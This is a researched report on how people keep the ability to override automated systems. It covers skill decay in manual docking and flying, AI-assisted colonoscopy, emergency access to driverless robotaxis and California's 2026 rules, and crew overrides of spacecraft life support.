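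Tsibliyev's colleagues had considered him one of the best TORU operators. At the average rate of skill loss in the 2025 review, four months without practice would reduce accuracy by about 0.3 standard deviations, which would still leave a very good operator above average. The March attempt had also failed, less than a month after his launch, when his training was fresh. Lack of practice may have made him slower to notice that the ship was approaching too fast. But a newly trained operator with the same picture and no speed reading could easily have failed too, so the design of the test seems to have been the larger cause.

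Russian managers accepted some of the blame. Valery Ryumin, who ran the Russian side of the Shuttle-Mir programme, told NASA that they had been wrongly encouraged by earlier successes and by commander Tsibliyev's simulator results on the ground (*Valery Ryumin's Comments at the STS-86 FRR (Flight Readiness Review)*, 1997). He added that they had agreed to leave the flight engineer out of the operation, and he promised to involve the flight engineer in future and to correct the training. The simulator results came from before launch, so they showed that Tsibliyev was ready in February but not whether he was still ready in June.

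### Practising docking during a mission

Crews can now practise in orbit. On the International Space Station, cosmonauts use a TORU computer simulator before a Progress arrives, in case automatic docking fails and they have to steer the ship. This shortens the time since their last practice from months to days.

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center and the Institute of Biomedical Problems in Moscow have studied how crews can keep their docking skills on long missions. Russian researchers had crews on Mir fly simulated dockings, and the two institutes later ran similar tests with volunteers isolated on the ground for months. They also developed a training program called 6df, named after a spacecraft's six degrees of freedom (three directions of travel and three of rotation). It starts with simple movements and adds others as the learner improves, so a slow learner gets more practice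 at each stage. A crew could use it on a long flight without an instructor.

A small simulator can record how accurately a crew member docks and whether that accuracy falls between sessions. But volunteers in an isolation chamber are not weightless or in danger, so their results are better evidence about forgetting than about performance in a real emergency. A simulator with a perfect picture and reliable distance readings would have prepared Tsibliyev poorly for the manual docking he attempted in June 1997.

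### Doctors who worked with AI

Some of the most direct evidence about losing skill to a learned system comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A learned image-recognition program can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how well doctors at four Polish centres performed colonoscopies without the program after they had begun using it regularly.

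The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the program arrived with 648 from the three months after. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower after the program arrived.

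The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the drop. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warning against blaming AI alone. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. In that period, doctors using AI found adenomas in only about 25% of examinations, also below the earlier unaided rate. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were searching less carefully even with AI.

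By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a reassuring signal that doctors who use such a program can improve. Both findings could be true of the doctors studied. A better test would be to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then compare how well they perform without it.

If the Polish result is real, it is worrying because the doctors had kept doing colonoscopies during the three months when a program was helping them look. A pilot who moves the controls by hand while following the flight director is in a similar position. Casner and colleagues thought this kind of flying probably does too little to keep instrument scanning sharp, so an employer shouldn't assume that hours on the job maintain every skill the job once required.

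### Setting up a practice programme

A practice programme should start by listing the situations in which a person would need the override and the skills each one requires. Tests can then measure those skills separately.

| Skill | Test | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Hand control | Fly a set path without automation; record errors in path and speed, and how much the pilot moves the controls | Simulator with realistic controls, or selected flights |
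| Instrument scanning | Let one display drift without a warning; record how long the pilot takes to notice | Hand flying without the flight director |
| Diagnosis | Introduce unfamiliar failures; record how many the pilot identifies correctly | Frequent short sessions, perhaps on a desktop simulator |
| Judgement | Mix real failures with false alarms; record missed and needless takeovers | Scenarios in which the pilot doesn't know whether anything will fail |

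Pilots' opinions of their own skill can't replace testing. In Ebbatson's study, 77% of pilots thought automation had weakened their flying, but Haslbeck and colleagues note that the pilots in Gillen's study rated themselves more highly than their performance justified.

The next step is to set a pass mark based on what the override must achieve, such as regaining stable control before the vehicle hits something. Suppose crews score 100% just after training and the lowest safe score is 80%. If skill decays exponentially with a time constant of 12 months, the score after t months is e^(−t/12). It reaches 80% when t = 12 × ln(1/0.8), or about 2.7 months, so the crew should practise again by then.

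The 12-month time constant is invented, and nobody has shown that a pilot's skill decays exponentially. The next table uses the half-lives from the 2025 review to show how the interval changes under other assumptions.

| Assumed decay | Time until the score reaches 80% |
|---|---|
| Exponential, 12-month time constant | 2.7 months |
| Exponential, half lost in 6.5 months (accuracy) | 2.1 months |
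| Straight line, half lost in 6.5 months (accuracy) | 2.6 months |
| Exponential, half lost in 13 months (speed) | 4.2 months |

The assumptions are good enough to set a first interval of two or three months, which retests can then correct. Each retest has to come before any practice in a session, because otherwise it measures how quickly people relearn rather than what they have kept. If crews averaged only 70% on a retest after 2.7 months, the time constant would be about 7.6 months, and they would need to practise every 1.7 months.

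An average of 80% would also leave about half of the crew below the pass mark. The interval should be short enough that nearly everyone passes at the end of it, or the weaker members should practise more often. Diagnosis may need a shorter interval than hand control, which is a good reason to keep their scores separate.

### Hand flying in service and in the simulator

The FAA and the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) both want pilots to keep their manual skills, but neither sets a minimum number of hand-flown approaches on passenger flights. A 2013 FAA safety alert encouraged but did not require airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. US airline pilots must make three takeoffs and landings every 90 days to stay current, but they can use the autopilot until shortly before touchdown.

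The FAA's firmer requirements apply to simulator training, where US airlines must train pilots in specific manoeuvres, including manual slow flight and manual flight without reliable airspeed readings. ICAO's guidance on evidence-based training treats manual control and the use of automation as separate competencies, and instructors assess both in varied scenarios. National authorities decide whether airlines may adopt evidence-based training. The FAA's list ensures that every crew practises handling certain known dangers. ICAO's approach is better suited to practising diagnosis, because a crew that knows which failure is coming doesn't have to work out what it is.

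Practising on passenger flights costs little and uses the real aircraft, but a mistake can do serious damage. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport by hand in fairly good weather. They had not selected the approach mode, so the flight director gave no guidance to descend, and the aircraft ended up slightly too high. They switched the flight director off and continued, but the pilot let the speed fall too far. The aircraft landed hard and its tail struck the runway, causing substantial damage. Pilots told Ebbatson they felt caught between taking this kind of risk and letting their skills fade.

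The earlier comparison of risks can show when such practice is worthwhile. Suppose, using invented figures, that the automation fails on one flight in a million in a way that would be fatal without intervention, and that hand flying one approach in ten raises the crew's chance of saving the flight from 60% to 70%. The practice would prevent 0.1 fatal accidents per million flights. Because only a tenth of approaches are hand-flown, it would be worthwhile if it added less than one fatal accident per million hand-flown approaches. An airline can reduce the added risk by choosing long runways, light traffic and good weather, and by having crews decide before the descent what they will switch off.

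Pilots can't practise everything this way. In most airspace above 29,000 feet, aircraft fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically and need an autopilot to hold their altitude, so pilots need a simulator to practise a failure like the one on Air France 447. Giving each pilot at an airline with 5,000 pilots half an hour of simulated hand flying every 2.7 months would take about 11,000 simulator hours a year, or nearly two simulators running 20 hours a day for 300 days. Desktop sessions for practising diagnosis would cost much less, and Casner and colleagues cite evidence that computer-based simulators may be enough for that kind of skill.

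## Vehicles with no driver: who outside can take control

Airline pilots can practise taking over from automation, but nobody in a robotaxi has trained to drive it, and often the car is empty. If it stops across the doors of a fire station, the people who might move it are in a remote office, in a company van some streets away, or on the pavement without knowing how to operate it. Who can take control depends on such things as locks, phone lines, company procedures and state law.

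### What people can do with a stopped robotaxi

When a passenger presses the pull-over button, the software chooses where to stop. Grabbing the wheel generally does nothing. According to Creative Collaboration's *Waymo's autonomous vehicle guide for first responders* (2022), this is a security feature, and Waymo's remote staff can enable manual driving after a crash or when police ask for it.

A car can request remote assistance when its software cannot determine with confidence what to do. Waymo's agents respond to the software's queries while it keeps driving, and Amazon's Zoox works similarly. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes over a radio link, which is riskier because pictures and commands take time to travel. With a total delay of half a second, a car at 30 mph covers nearly 7 metres before a command takes effect, compared with about one metre at 5 mph. Tesla has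 told a US senator that its staff can drive a robotaxi remotely at low speed as a last resort.

Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) describes what emergency workers can do with the company's Jaguar cars.

| Action | Who can do it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the car still | Anyone who opens a door | The door must stay open until someone turns the car off or cuts a low-voltage cable |
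| Drive it away | An emergency worker, once Waymo's staff authorise manual mode | The worker must reach Waymo and may have to prove their identity |
| Have Waymo drive it away | Waymo's roadside staff | They have to travel to the scene |
| Tow it | A recovery crew, preferably with a flatbed truck | Towing it on its wheels can cause serious damage |

The steering wheel has "disengage" buttons, but pressing one only starts a call to Waymo. The gear selector, parking brake and start button don't respond until Waymo's staff authorise manual mode. According to the guide, emergency workers who can't reach Waymo should move the car by whatever means are appropriate and expect damage to its sensors.

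A firefighter can therefore stop the car without Waymo's permission, breaking a window if the doors are locked, but needs permission to drive it away. A firefighter can't drive a Zoox car at all, because it has no steering wheel or pedals.

### What San Francisco's firefighters and police asked for

San Francisco's complaints began in 2022, soon after Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors, started carrying passengers in cars with no driver. That April, a fire engine pulled into the oncoming lane to pass a garbage truck and met a Cruise car, which stopped and didn't back up. The engine got through only after the garbage truck's driver moved out of the way. In January 2023, firefighters broke the window of another Cruise car to keep it from driving over their hoses.

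San Francisco had reports of almost 600 unexpected stops by driverless cars by August 2023, according to slides in the city's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). The fire department had written roughly 50 reports of interference that year, and the number soon rose to 55. Cruise and Waymo didn't disclose their own counts.

Mission Local (2023) describes two of the fire department's reports of driverless cars blocking Engine 2. On 5 June 2023, a Waymo car blocked the engine in its station during an urgent call. A Waymo employee tried to override the car, which took over two minutes to move. Two days later, a driverless car blocked the same engine. Firefighters connected with a Waymo employee remotely, but it took more than eight minutes to get the car into manual mode. The main US standard for city fire departments allows four minutes for the first engine's whole journey to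 a fire.

A city transport official said in Mission Local's *SF cops, firefighters vent prior to big vote on driverless car expansion* (2023) that calls for help could also go unanswered for several minutes. These accounts come from one side of the dispute and don't establish that a delay injured anyone, but they show that reaching a company employee didn't always get a car moved quickly.

Emergency workers wanted to be able to move the cars but did not want to be responsible for moving them. After police had to put a Waymo car in park beside a charged fire hose and wait for the company to collect it, San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said it was not her department's job to "babysit" the vehicles (KUNC's *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars* (2023)). The city's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), made the same complaint in a December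 2025 letter written with the police and fire departments. It reported waits of up to 90 minutes for company staff to reach the scene and objected to police and firefighters serving as "valets" for disabled cars.

The letter also asks for each car to have an exterior light or other signal showing that it will stay stopped. At one crash with injured people in an overturned vehicle, firefighters found as many as five or six driverless cars stopped nearby. They couldn't tell whether the cars would start moving, so they built barriers to protect themselves and the patients. Opening a door on every car, or phoning about each one, would have taken people away from the rescue.

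The companies have given emergency workers hotlines, training and manual mode on request. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 of them in person. It has not given them manual control without its permission, and Waymo (2024) describes its arrangements for disengaging a car as "secure protocols". Security is a real concern because a control that any bystander could use would let a thief drive off with the car and its passenger. Companies have said less in public about liability, but they also have reason to worry about who pays if an untrained officer crashes the car. Verifying the caller by phone reduces both risks, but it adds minutes and doesn't work if the phone network is down.

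### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to clear the lane after a side impact, so it pulled toward the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

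The car was connected to Cruise's remote staff, who were on the loop, so it didn't need their approval to move. None of them stopped it. If it gained speed steadily, it covered the 20 feet in about three and a half seconds, which was too little time for someone watching video to work out that a woman was under the car and send a command.

Pulling over is sensible after a flat tyre but dangerous after hitting a person. After such a collision, it is safer for the car to stay where it is until a human has looked and decided whether it should move. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay still after certain collisions.

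Cruise also failed to tell regulators clearly about the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. According to Land Line, Assemblymember Phil Ting, who wrote the state's new law on emergency access, listed the dragging among the incidents that prompted it.

### The power cut of December 2025

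Having a car wait for a human is safer only if one is available. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, according to Hoodline (2025), and many Waymo cars stalled at intersections with their hazard lights on.

The cars' software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as a human driver should. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

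Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. But the distinction is not so clear, because the software generated the requests. Waymo ordered the fleet to park and brought the cars back to its depots in waves, and afterwards updated the software to give cars more information about regional power cuts (Smart Cities Dive).

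More staff might not have freed every car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. A remote worker can't help a car that has no connection. Some robotaxis were also blocking others. A commentary by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each car's request separately.

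An earthquake could cause all of these problems at once, along with more fires and injuries. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake.

### How many remote staff are enough

The number of remote staff a fleet needs depends on how close together the calls arrive. Suppose 1,000 cars each need one two-minute intervention in an hour. That is 2,000 minutes of work, and one person can do at most 60 minutes of it, so the company needs at least 34 people.

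Thirty-four people are enough only if the calls arrive evenly and nobody takes a break. The table shows what happens otherwise. The figures for random calls come from Erlang's formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, and are based on the assumption that call lengths vary around the two-minute average.

| When the 1,000 calls arrive | Staff | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over an hour | 34 | Almost no waiting |
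| At random over an hour | 34 | Average wait of about 2.6 minutes |
| At random over an hour | 40 | About 96% of calls answered within 30 seconds |
| Evenly over ten minutes | 34 | Average wait of about 24 minutes; the last car waits about 48 |
| Evenly over ten minutes | 200 | Almost no waiting |

Six extra remote assistants can handle the normal variation in calls during a busy hour, but a power cut requires 166 extra. No company will keep that many idle on a normal day. Waymo told the same senator in early 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars. At two minutes a call, they could answer 350 calls in ten minutes, so simultaneous calls from a third of the fleet, about 1,000 cars, would overwhelm them.

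Preventing the calls would take fewer staff than answering them. If the company changed the software so that nine cars in ten crossed a dark signal without asking, 20 people could handle the calls from the same ten minutes. Staff could also confirm a decision once for a whole district, or tell cars to park before they get there. These measures reduce human checking, so the company should first test how often the cars would have been wrong without it. A car that has just hit something should still wait for a person.

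The emergency phone line also needs its own staff. If the people who answer firefighters also handle requests from cars that need help, a call about a blocked fire engine may be 800th in the queue.

### California's rules since July 2026

California now sets time limits for some of this. The governor signed California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) on 27 September 2024, and its emergency provisions have applied since 1 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted matching regulations on 28 April 2026, with emergency response rules that also apply from 1 July. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains the final text for commercial services.

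| What the company must do | Time limit | When the clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the emergency phone line | 30 seconds | A remote worker picks up |
| Answer the voice link on the car | 30 seconds | The emergency worker reaches a remote worker |
| Respond to an order to leave or avoid an area | 2 minutes | The company sends the instruction to its cars |
| Immobilise the car, move it as directed, or let an emergency worker move it | None | |
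| Send staff to the scene | None | |

A company can meet both the 30-second and two-minute limits while its car is still in the way. When a driverless car trapped Engine 2 for the second time, firefighters were connected to a Waymo employee and still waited more than eight minutes for manual mode. The same delay could happen today without breaking the 30-second limit, which covers only the time taken to connect the call. When an area has to be cleared, the company has two minutes to instruct its cars to leave, but they can take longer to get out. A useful limit would run from the emergency worker's request until the car is out of the way.

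The regulations don't require a manual override either. If a car has one, the company must let police and firefighters use it and train them to do so. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists "access to manual vehicle override systems" among the requirements but omits the condition that the car must have an override. A company can avoid this duty by building a car with no manual controls, though its remote staff must still be able to immobilise the car and move it as directed.

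The law does not require the voice link or override access on vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, unless they are passenger vehicles, but the phone line and area-clearing orders still apply. The DMV's text lists emergency duties only for lighter vehicles, so anyone planning for driverless lorries will also need the statute.

The DMV granted one of San Francisco's requests. A draft would have kept a cleared area closed until the agency that closed it lifted the order. SFMTA (2025) said in June that this would burden dispatchers during an emergency, and in the final text the order expires at a set time unless an official extends it. The city also asked for a status signal on the outside of the vehicle and a time limit for field staff, but got neither. The DMV requires only an indicator inside the cabin.

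The city had also asked for monthly figures on how quickly companies answer emergency calls. Instead, companies certify in their permit applications that they meet the limits. If the DMV finds a problem, it can reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a person in each car. To learn about slow responses, though, it may have to rely on complaints from the people who were kept waiting.

Another bill would have dealt with several of these gaps. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *SB 1246* describes a requirement for every commercial car running without a human driver to have a manual override that emergency workers, tow operators and others could use. Companies would also have to clear their cars from important places, such as intersections and emergency routes, within 5 minutes of detecting an obstruction if the car could drive, or within 30 minutes if it needed field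 staff or a tow truck. The DMV's 2026 regulations contain neither requirement.

### Federal and UN rules

The US government regulates how vehicles are built, and the states mostly regulate how people use them. This limits what California can demand. The law firm Covington warns in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that federal law may override even the state's requirements for a voice link and a cabin indicator. A state rule that every robotaxi must have a steering wheel would be easier to challenge than either of these.

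No federal rule requires robotaxis to have an override for emergency workers. But many federal safety standards assume a driver is present, for example by specifying a brake pedal. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) removed that assumption from its crash-protection standards in 2022, and in September 2025 it announced plans to revise others, including those on gear selection, windscreen wipers and lights.

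Until the standards change, a company whose car doesn't meet them needs an exemption. One kind lets a manufacturer sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year if it shows, among other things, that they are about as safe as vehicles that comply. Another covers research and demonstrations. NHTSA opened it to American-built vehicles in 2025, and Zoox received the first such exemption that August. California accepts a car without manual controls if it meets the federal standards or has an exemption. NHTSA can attach conditions to an exemption, so it could use them to ask how a fire crew would move the car.

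The UN's regulation on motorway automation gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over, so it doesn't suit a car with no driver. In January 2026 a UN working group approved a draft regulation for automated driving more generally and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. The draft relies on audits, tests, monitoring in service and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. A UN regulation adopted in June normally takes effect early the next year in the countries that apply it. American companies certify their own vehicles, so a UN regulation would change US requirements only if NHTSA wrote its own rule.

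A safety case could cover moving a stalled car out of an ambulance's way, but only if the company or the authority reviewing the case counts this as part of safety. A car that stops whenever its software cannot determine how to proceed may have an excellent crash record and still block a street.

### Driving consoles on driverless metros

Driverless metros run conventional software, and many have kept manual controls for trained staff. On London's Docklands Light Railway, an attendant rides each train and can unlock a driving console at the front. Copenhagen's metro and Vancouver's SkyTrain run trains without attendants, but roving staff can board a stalled train, open a covered console and drive it. They normally drive at low speed, with permission from a control room that keeps other trains away.

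Passengers can't open the console, but staff who have practised with it can, without needing a distant office to enable it. Staff can also use it to move a train when its automatic control has failed, if the motors and brakes still work.

Metros have some advantages over driverless cars. A train can't leave its track, and a city has dozens or hundreds of trains on a few lines rather than thousands of cars across its streets. Staff can wait at stations near where trains are likely to stop. But a train that stalls between stations may hold up the whole line while someone walks to it, so trained staff need to be nearby.

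Putting an attendant in every robotaxi would defeat much of the purpose of building it, but companies could copy the locked console. Lifts in many American buildings already have a similar control, which firefighters unlock with a key to take the lift out of automatic service and run it themselves, without phoning the manufacturer. People have copied and sold some of those keys, and a copied robotaxi key might open thousands of cars. An electronic key issued to a named officer would be safer if the car could check it without a network connection, limit the speed and record who used it. A car without a steering wheel would also need a socket for a small hand controller.

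## Life support in spacecraft and habitats

If life-support equipment stops for long enough, the people who depend on it die, whereas a stalled robotaxi may do no more than block a street. Most life-support faults act slowly, though, so a crew may have hours to check whether the software is right, while pilots and drivers often have seconds. The life-support systems now in orbit run conventional software.

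### What the software controls

Life-support software compares sensor readings with target values, called set points, and adjusts valves, fans, pumps and heaters to correct any difference. Engineers measure oxygen and carbon dioxide by partial pressure, the part of the total pressure that each gas contributes. At sea level, total air pressure is about 101 kilopascals (kPa), or 760 millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

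Most of the limits below come from Volume 2 of NASA-STD-3001, the agency's standard for crew health and performance, which NASA (2026) reissued in July as Revision F. The water figure comes from NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)*, an engineers' guide to an earlier revision.

| Quantity | NASA's limit or target | Usual means of control |
|---|---|---|
| Total pressure | Above 34.5 kPa and up to 103 kPa | Release nitrogen or oxygen, or vent air |
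| Inspired oxygen | 145 to 155 mmHg | Release oxygen from tanks or make it from water |
| Carbon dioxide | No more than 3 mmHg, averaged over an hour | Blow air through a material that absorbs the gas |
| Temperature | 18 to 27 °C | Carry heat outside in a coolant |
| Humidity | 25 to 75% | Condense water out of the air |
| Drinking water | At least 2.5 litres per person per day | Store it and recycle waste water |

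The pressure of inspired oxygen, in mmHg, is (P − 47) × F, where P is the cabin pressure in mmHg, F is the fraction of oxygen in dry air, and 47 mmHg is the pressure of water vapour in the airways. At sea level, it is (760 − 47) × 0.21, or about 150 mmHg.

These quantities affect one another, so correcting one by hand can upset another. Suppose a leak lowers the cabin pressure from 101 to 70 kPa and someone refills the cabin with pure oxygen. The pressure returns to normal, but oxygen now makes up about 45% of the air instead of 21%. Under US workplace rules, air with more than 23.5% oxygen counts as oxygen-enriched, and fires burn much more fiercely in it.

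### Four kinds of override

Closing a valve by hand is the simplest override. Clause V2 9025 of NASA-STD-3001 requires a way to shut off fluids, including gases. NASA expects the valves to be close to where people service the equipment and usable in the bulkiest clothing a crew member might wear. A hand valve should also have a position sensor, because without one the software may keep trying to raise the pressure in a line that someone has closed.

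Isolating a module means shutting its hatch, which takes longer if anything runs through the opening. Cables ran through the hatch to Mir's Spektr module. NASA-STD-3001 now has a clause on hatches titled "No Drag-Throughs".

Crews can also start a backup by hand, but the backup may itself be dangerous. Mir carried canisters that released oxygen when a crew member ignited them. In February 1997 one burst into flames and filled the station with smoke.

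Refusing an automatic shutdown is the hardest of the four to judge. Software might switch off a carbon dioxide scrubber because a sensor indicates that its heater is too hot. Refusing the shutdown would keep a working scrubber running if the sensor is wrong, but could start a fire if the sensor is right. The crew seldom need to decide at once, because a cabin can do without its scrubber for hours. It is usually safer to let the shutdown go ahead and have the crew restart the scrubber after checking the heater with a second sensor. A spacesuit holds much less air, so the same shutdown there would leave far less time.

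### How long a crew has

A designer can estimate the time to effect from the size of the cabin. Suppose that four people share a sealed cabin of 100 cubic metres at 295 K (22 °C), and that each exhales 1.04 kg of carbon dioxide a day. If the scrubber stops, they add 0.173 kg an hour, or 3.94 moles. By the ideal gas law, the pressure of carbon dioxide rises each hour by

nRT/V = 3.94 × 8.314 × 295 / 100 ≈ 97 pascals, or 0.72 mmHg.

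Carbon dioxide therefore takes about 8 hours to rise by 6 mmHg. If the cabin started at 2 mmHg, it would pass NASA's limit of 3 mmHg in under an hour and a half and reach 8 mmHg after 8 hours, when some of the crew might have headaches. It would take about 39 hours to reach 30 mmHg, roughly the level that US workplace safety officials class as immediately dangerous. NASA leaves each program to set its own emergency limit for carbon dioxide, so a designer needs that figure before working out how long the crew have.

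The calculation assumes that fans mix the air evenly. In weightlessness, warm breath doesn't rise, so without a fan it can collect around a person's face. In a closed sleeping compartment of 2 cubic metres, one person exhaling carbon dioxide at the same average rate would raise its level by 6 mmHg in about 40 minutes. A sleeper exhales less than average, but a fan failure still needs a quicker response than a scrubber failure.

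A leak can be much faster. Air escaping into a vacuum reaches the speed of sound in the hole, so the loss depends on the cabin pressure and the size of the hole. The time for the pressure to fall from p₀ to p₁ is

t = V / (0.58 × A × c) × ln(p₀/p₁),

where V is the cabin volume, A is the area of the hole and c is the speed of sound in the cabin, about 344 metres per second. For a hole of 1 square centimetre in the same 100-cubic-metre cabin, the pressure falls from 101 to 70 kPa in about 31 minutes. This assumes a constant temperature, ideal flow through the hole and no air added from tanks. A real hole with sharp edges lets less air through, which might stretch the time to 40 or 50 minutes.

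People can still work at 70 kPa, about the pressure at an altitude of 3,000 metres. But by the formula above, inspired oxygen would fall below 122 mmHg, the lowest level NASA allows in a cabin, after only 16 minutes. The next table compares these faults with others in the same cabin. The oxygen figure assumes that the scrubber still works and that each person uses 1.08 kg of oxygen a day, the amount NASA calculates for a day with exercise.

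| Fault | Point reached | Time | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hole of 10 square centimetres | 70 kPa | 3 minutes | Crew close to a hatch, or an automatic system |
| Hole of 1 square centimetre | 70 kPa | 31 minutes | Crew |
| Scrubber stops | Carbon dioxide up by 6 mmHg | 8 hours | Crew, with help from the ground |
| Oxygen supply stops | Inspired oxygen of 122 mmHg | 28 hours | Crew, with help from the ground |
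| Hole of 1 square millimetre | 70 kPa | 2 days | Crew, with help from the ground |

A slow leak gives controllers and crew time to respond. On the night of 29 August 2018, controllers noticed that the International Space Station was losing air, but so slowly that they let the crew sleep. The next day the crew found a hole about 2 millimetres wide in a docked Soyuz capsule and sealed it with epoxy. In a station of about 900 cubic metres, a hole that size would take roughly six days to lower the pressure to 70 kPa.

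### Nauka: a command nobody could send

A crew can have enough time to act and still be unable to reach the control they need. On 29 July 2021, about three hours after Russia's Nauka module docked with the International Space Station (ISS), its thrusters began firing as if to back away. Russian officials blamed a software fault. Neither the seven people aboard nor NASA's controllers in Houston could switch the thrusters off, because Nauka took such commands directly from ground stations in Russia. The ISS would not pass over one of those ground stations for more than an hour.

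Controllers fired thrusters on another Russian module and on a docked cargo ship to counter Nauka's thrust. The station still turned about one and a half times, at up to 0.56 degrees per second, before Nauka's thrusters stopped, apparently because they had run out of usable propellant. At that top speed, a full turn takes about 11 minutes, so the station could have turned six times before controllers were next able to send the command.

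Life support depends on which way a station points, because its solar panels have to face the Sun and its radiators have to shed heat. Its antennas also have to point the right way, and Houston lost contact twice for several minutes during the turn. The crew was unharmed, mainly because the station's other thrusters could oppose the faulty ones.

A shutoff command is of little use if the only people who can send it are out of radio range. Before a new module docks, its designers should give someone aboard the station a way to cut power to the module's thrusters, and controllers should check that this shutoff works. The same applies to any heater, pump or valve that could endanger the crew before the next radio contact.

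### The false ammonia alarm of January 2015

The station's external cooling pipes carry poisonous ammonia and take heat from water pipes inside. If the barrier between them broke, ammonia could leak into the water and then into the cabin. Early on 14 January 2015, an alarm indicated that this might have happened. Controllers saw the pressure rise in one of the water loops and later in the cabin.

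The station's commander, Butch Wilmore, and the two other astronauts in the American part of the station put on masks. They joined their three Russian colleagues in the Russian part, which has no ammonia, and shut the hatch. Controllers switched off nonessential equipment. About eleven hours after the alarm, two of the crew put on masks, went back, sampled the air and found no ammonia. Engineers traced the false reading to a box that relays data between the station's equipment and its computers. Turning the box off and on cleared the error.

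The crew were right to leave, even though the alarm was false. The six of them lost most of a working day, but ignoring a real leak could have killed some of them within minutes. Leaving would have been worthwhile even if only one such alarm in a hundred were real. Crews can accept many needless retreats because each one is very unlikely to be fatal. Abandoning the station for Earth would need stronger evidence, because the crew could not return the same day.

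If two readings reach the computers through the same box, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A crew needs at least one measurement that arrives by another route, as the air samples did.

People are tempted to switch an alarm off after it sounds falsely. NASA-STD-3001 gives the crew two ways to silence it. Clause V2 10177 lets the crew suppress an alarm, which stops its light and sound, but the software still displays a message and records the event. V2 10155 lets them inhibit an alarm that is out of service, which stops the software from monitoring for the problem. V2 10156 requires the system to report which alarms are inhibited, in case the crew forget. If nobody yet knows why a toxic-gas alarm keeps sounding, the crew should suppress it rather than inhibit it, and check the air with a separate instrument.

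### Working without help from Earth

Clause 4.3.9 of NASA-STD-8719.29, the human-rating standard, requires that any function whose loss would be catastrophic run autonomously on a crewed spacecraft. "Autonomous" here means independent of Earth, so a crew member turning a valve could be part of an autonomous system. The clause is therefore compatible with clauses 4.4.2 and 4.5.1, which let crews override software and fly by hand.

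NASA's *Autonomous Operation*, a guide to the clause for software engineers, goes further and advises that critical functions must also make themselves safe if the crew are absent or incapacitated. A hand valve alone would not do this. Designers should agree with NASA which interpretation applies before choosing equipment. The stricter one is safer for life support, because low oxygen or high carbon dioxide can impair the people who are supposed to take over.

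Crews farther from Earth need to be able to handle more faults themselves. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, so getting an answer from Earth can take up to 45 minutes. In that time, pressure in the cabin with the 1-square-centimetre hole would fall to about 59 kPa, while carbon dioxide in the cabin with the failed scrubber would rise by only about 0.5 mmHg. People on Earth could still help a Mars crew repair a scrubber, but the crew would have to find and seal the leak themselves. The Sun also blocks radio contact for about two weeks roughly every 26 months, and during that time the crew would have to handle slow faults alone too.

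NASA notes that it has been able to leave some maintenance problems for ground staff to solve during a mission, but that the communication delay to Mars will rule out real-time guidance. Clause V2 9112 requires designers to make repairs short enough to finish within the time to effect. If replacing a scrubber takes 12 hours and the crew have only 8, the designer has to add a second scrubber or a supply of absorbent canisters.

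### What NASA-STD-3001 requires of automation

Several clauses of Volume 2, Revision F determine what a life-support override should include.

| Clause | What the system must provide | Example in life support |
|---|---|---|
| V2 6017 | Local and remote control of pressure, humidity, temperature, ventilation and oxygen | A crew warm an empty module before entering it |
| V2 10161 | The system's present state, health and settings, and a projection of its future state | A display shows when carbon dioxide will reach its limit |
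| V2 10164 | An indication of whether a person or the system should do a task | A message tells the crew to open a valve themselves |
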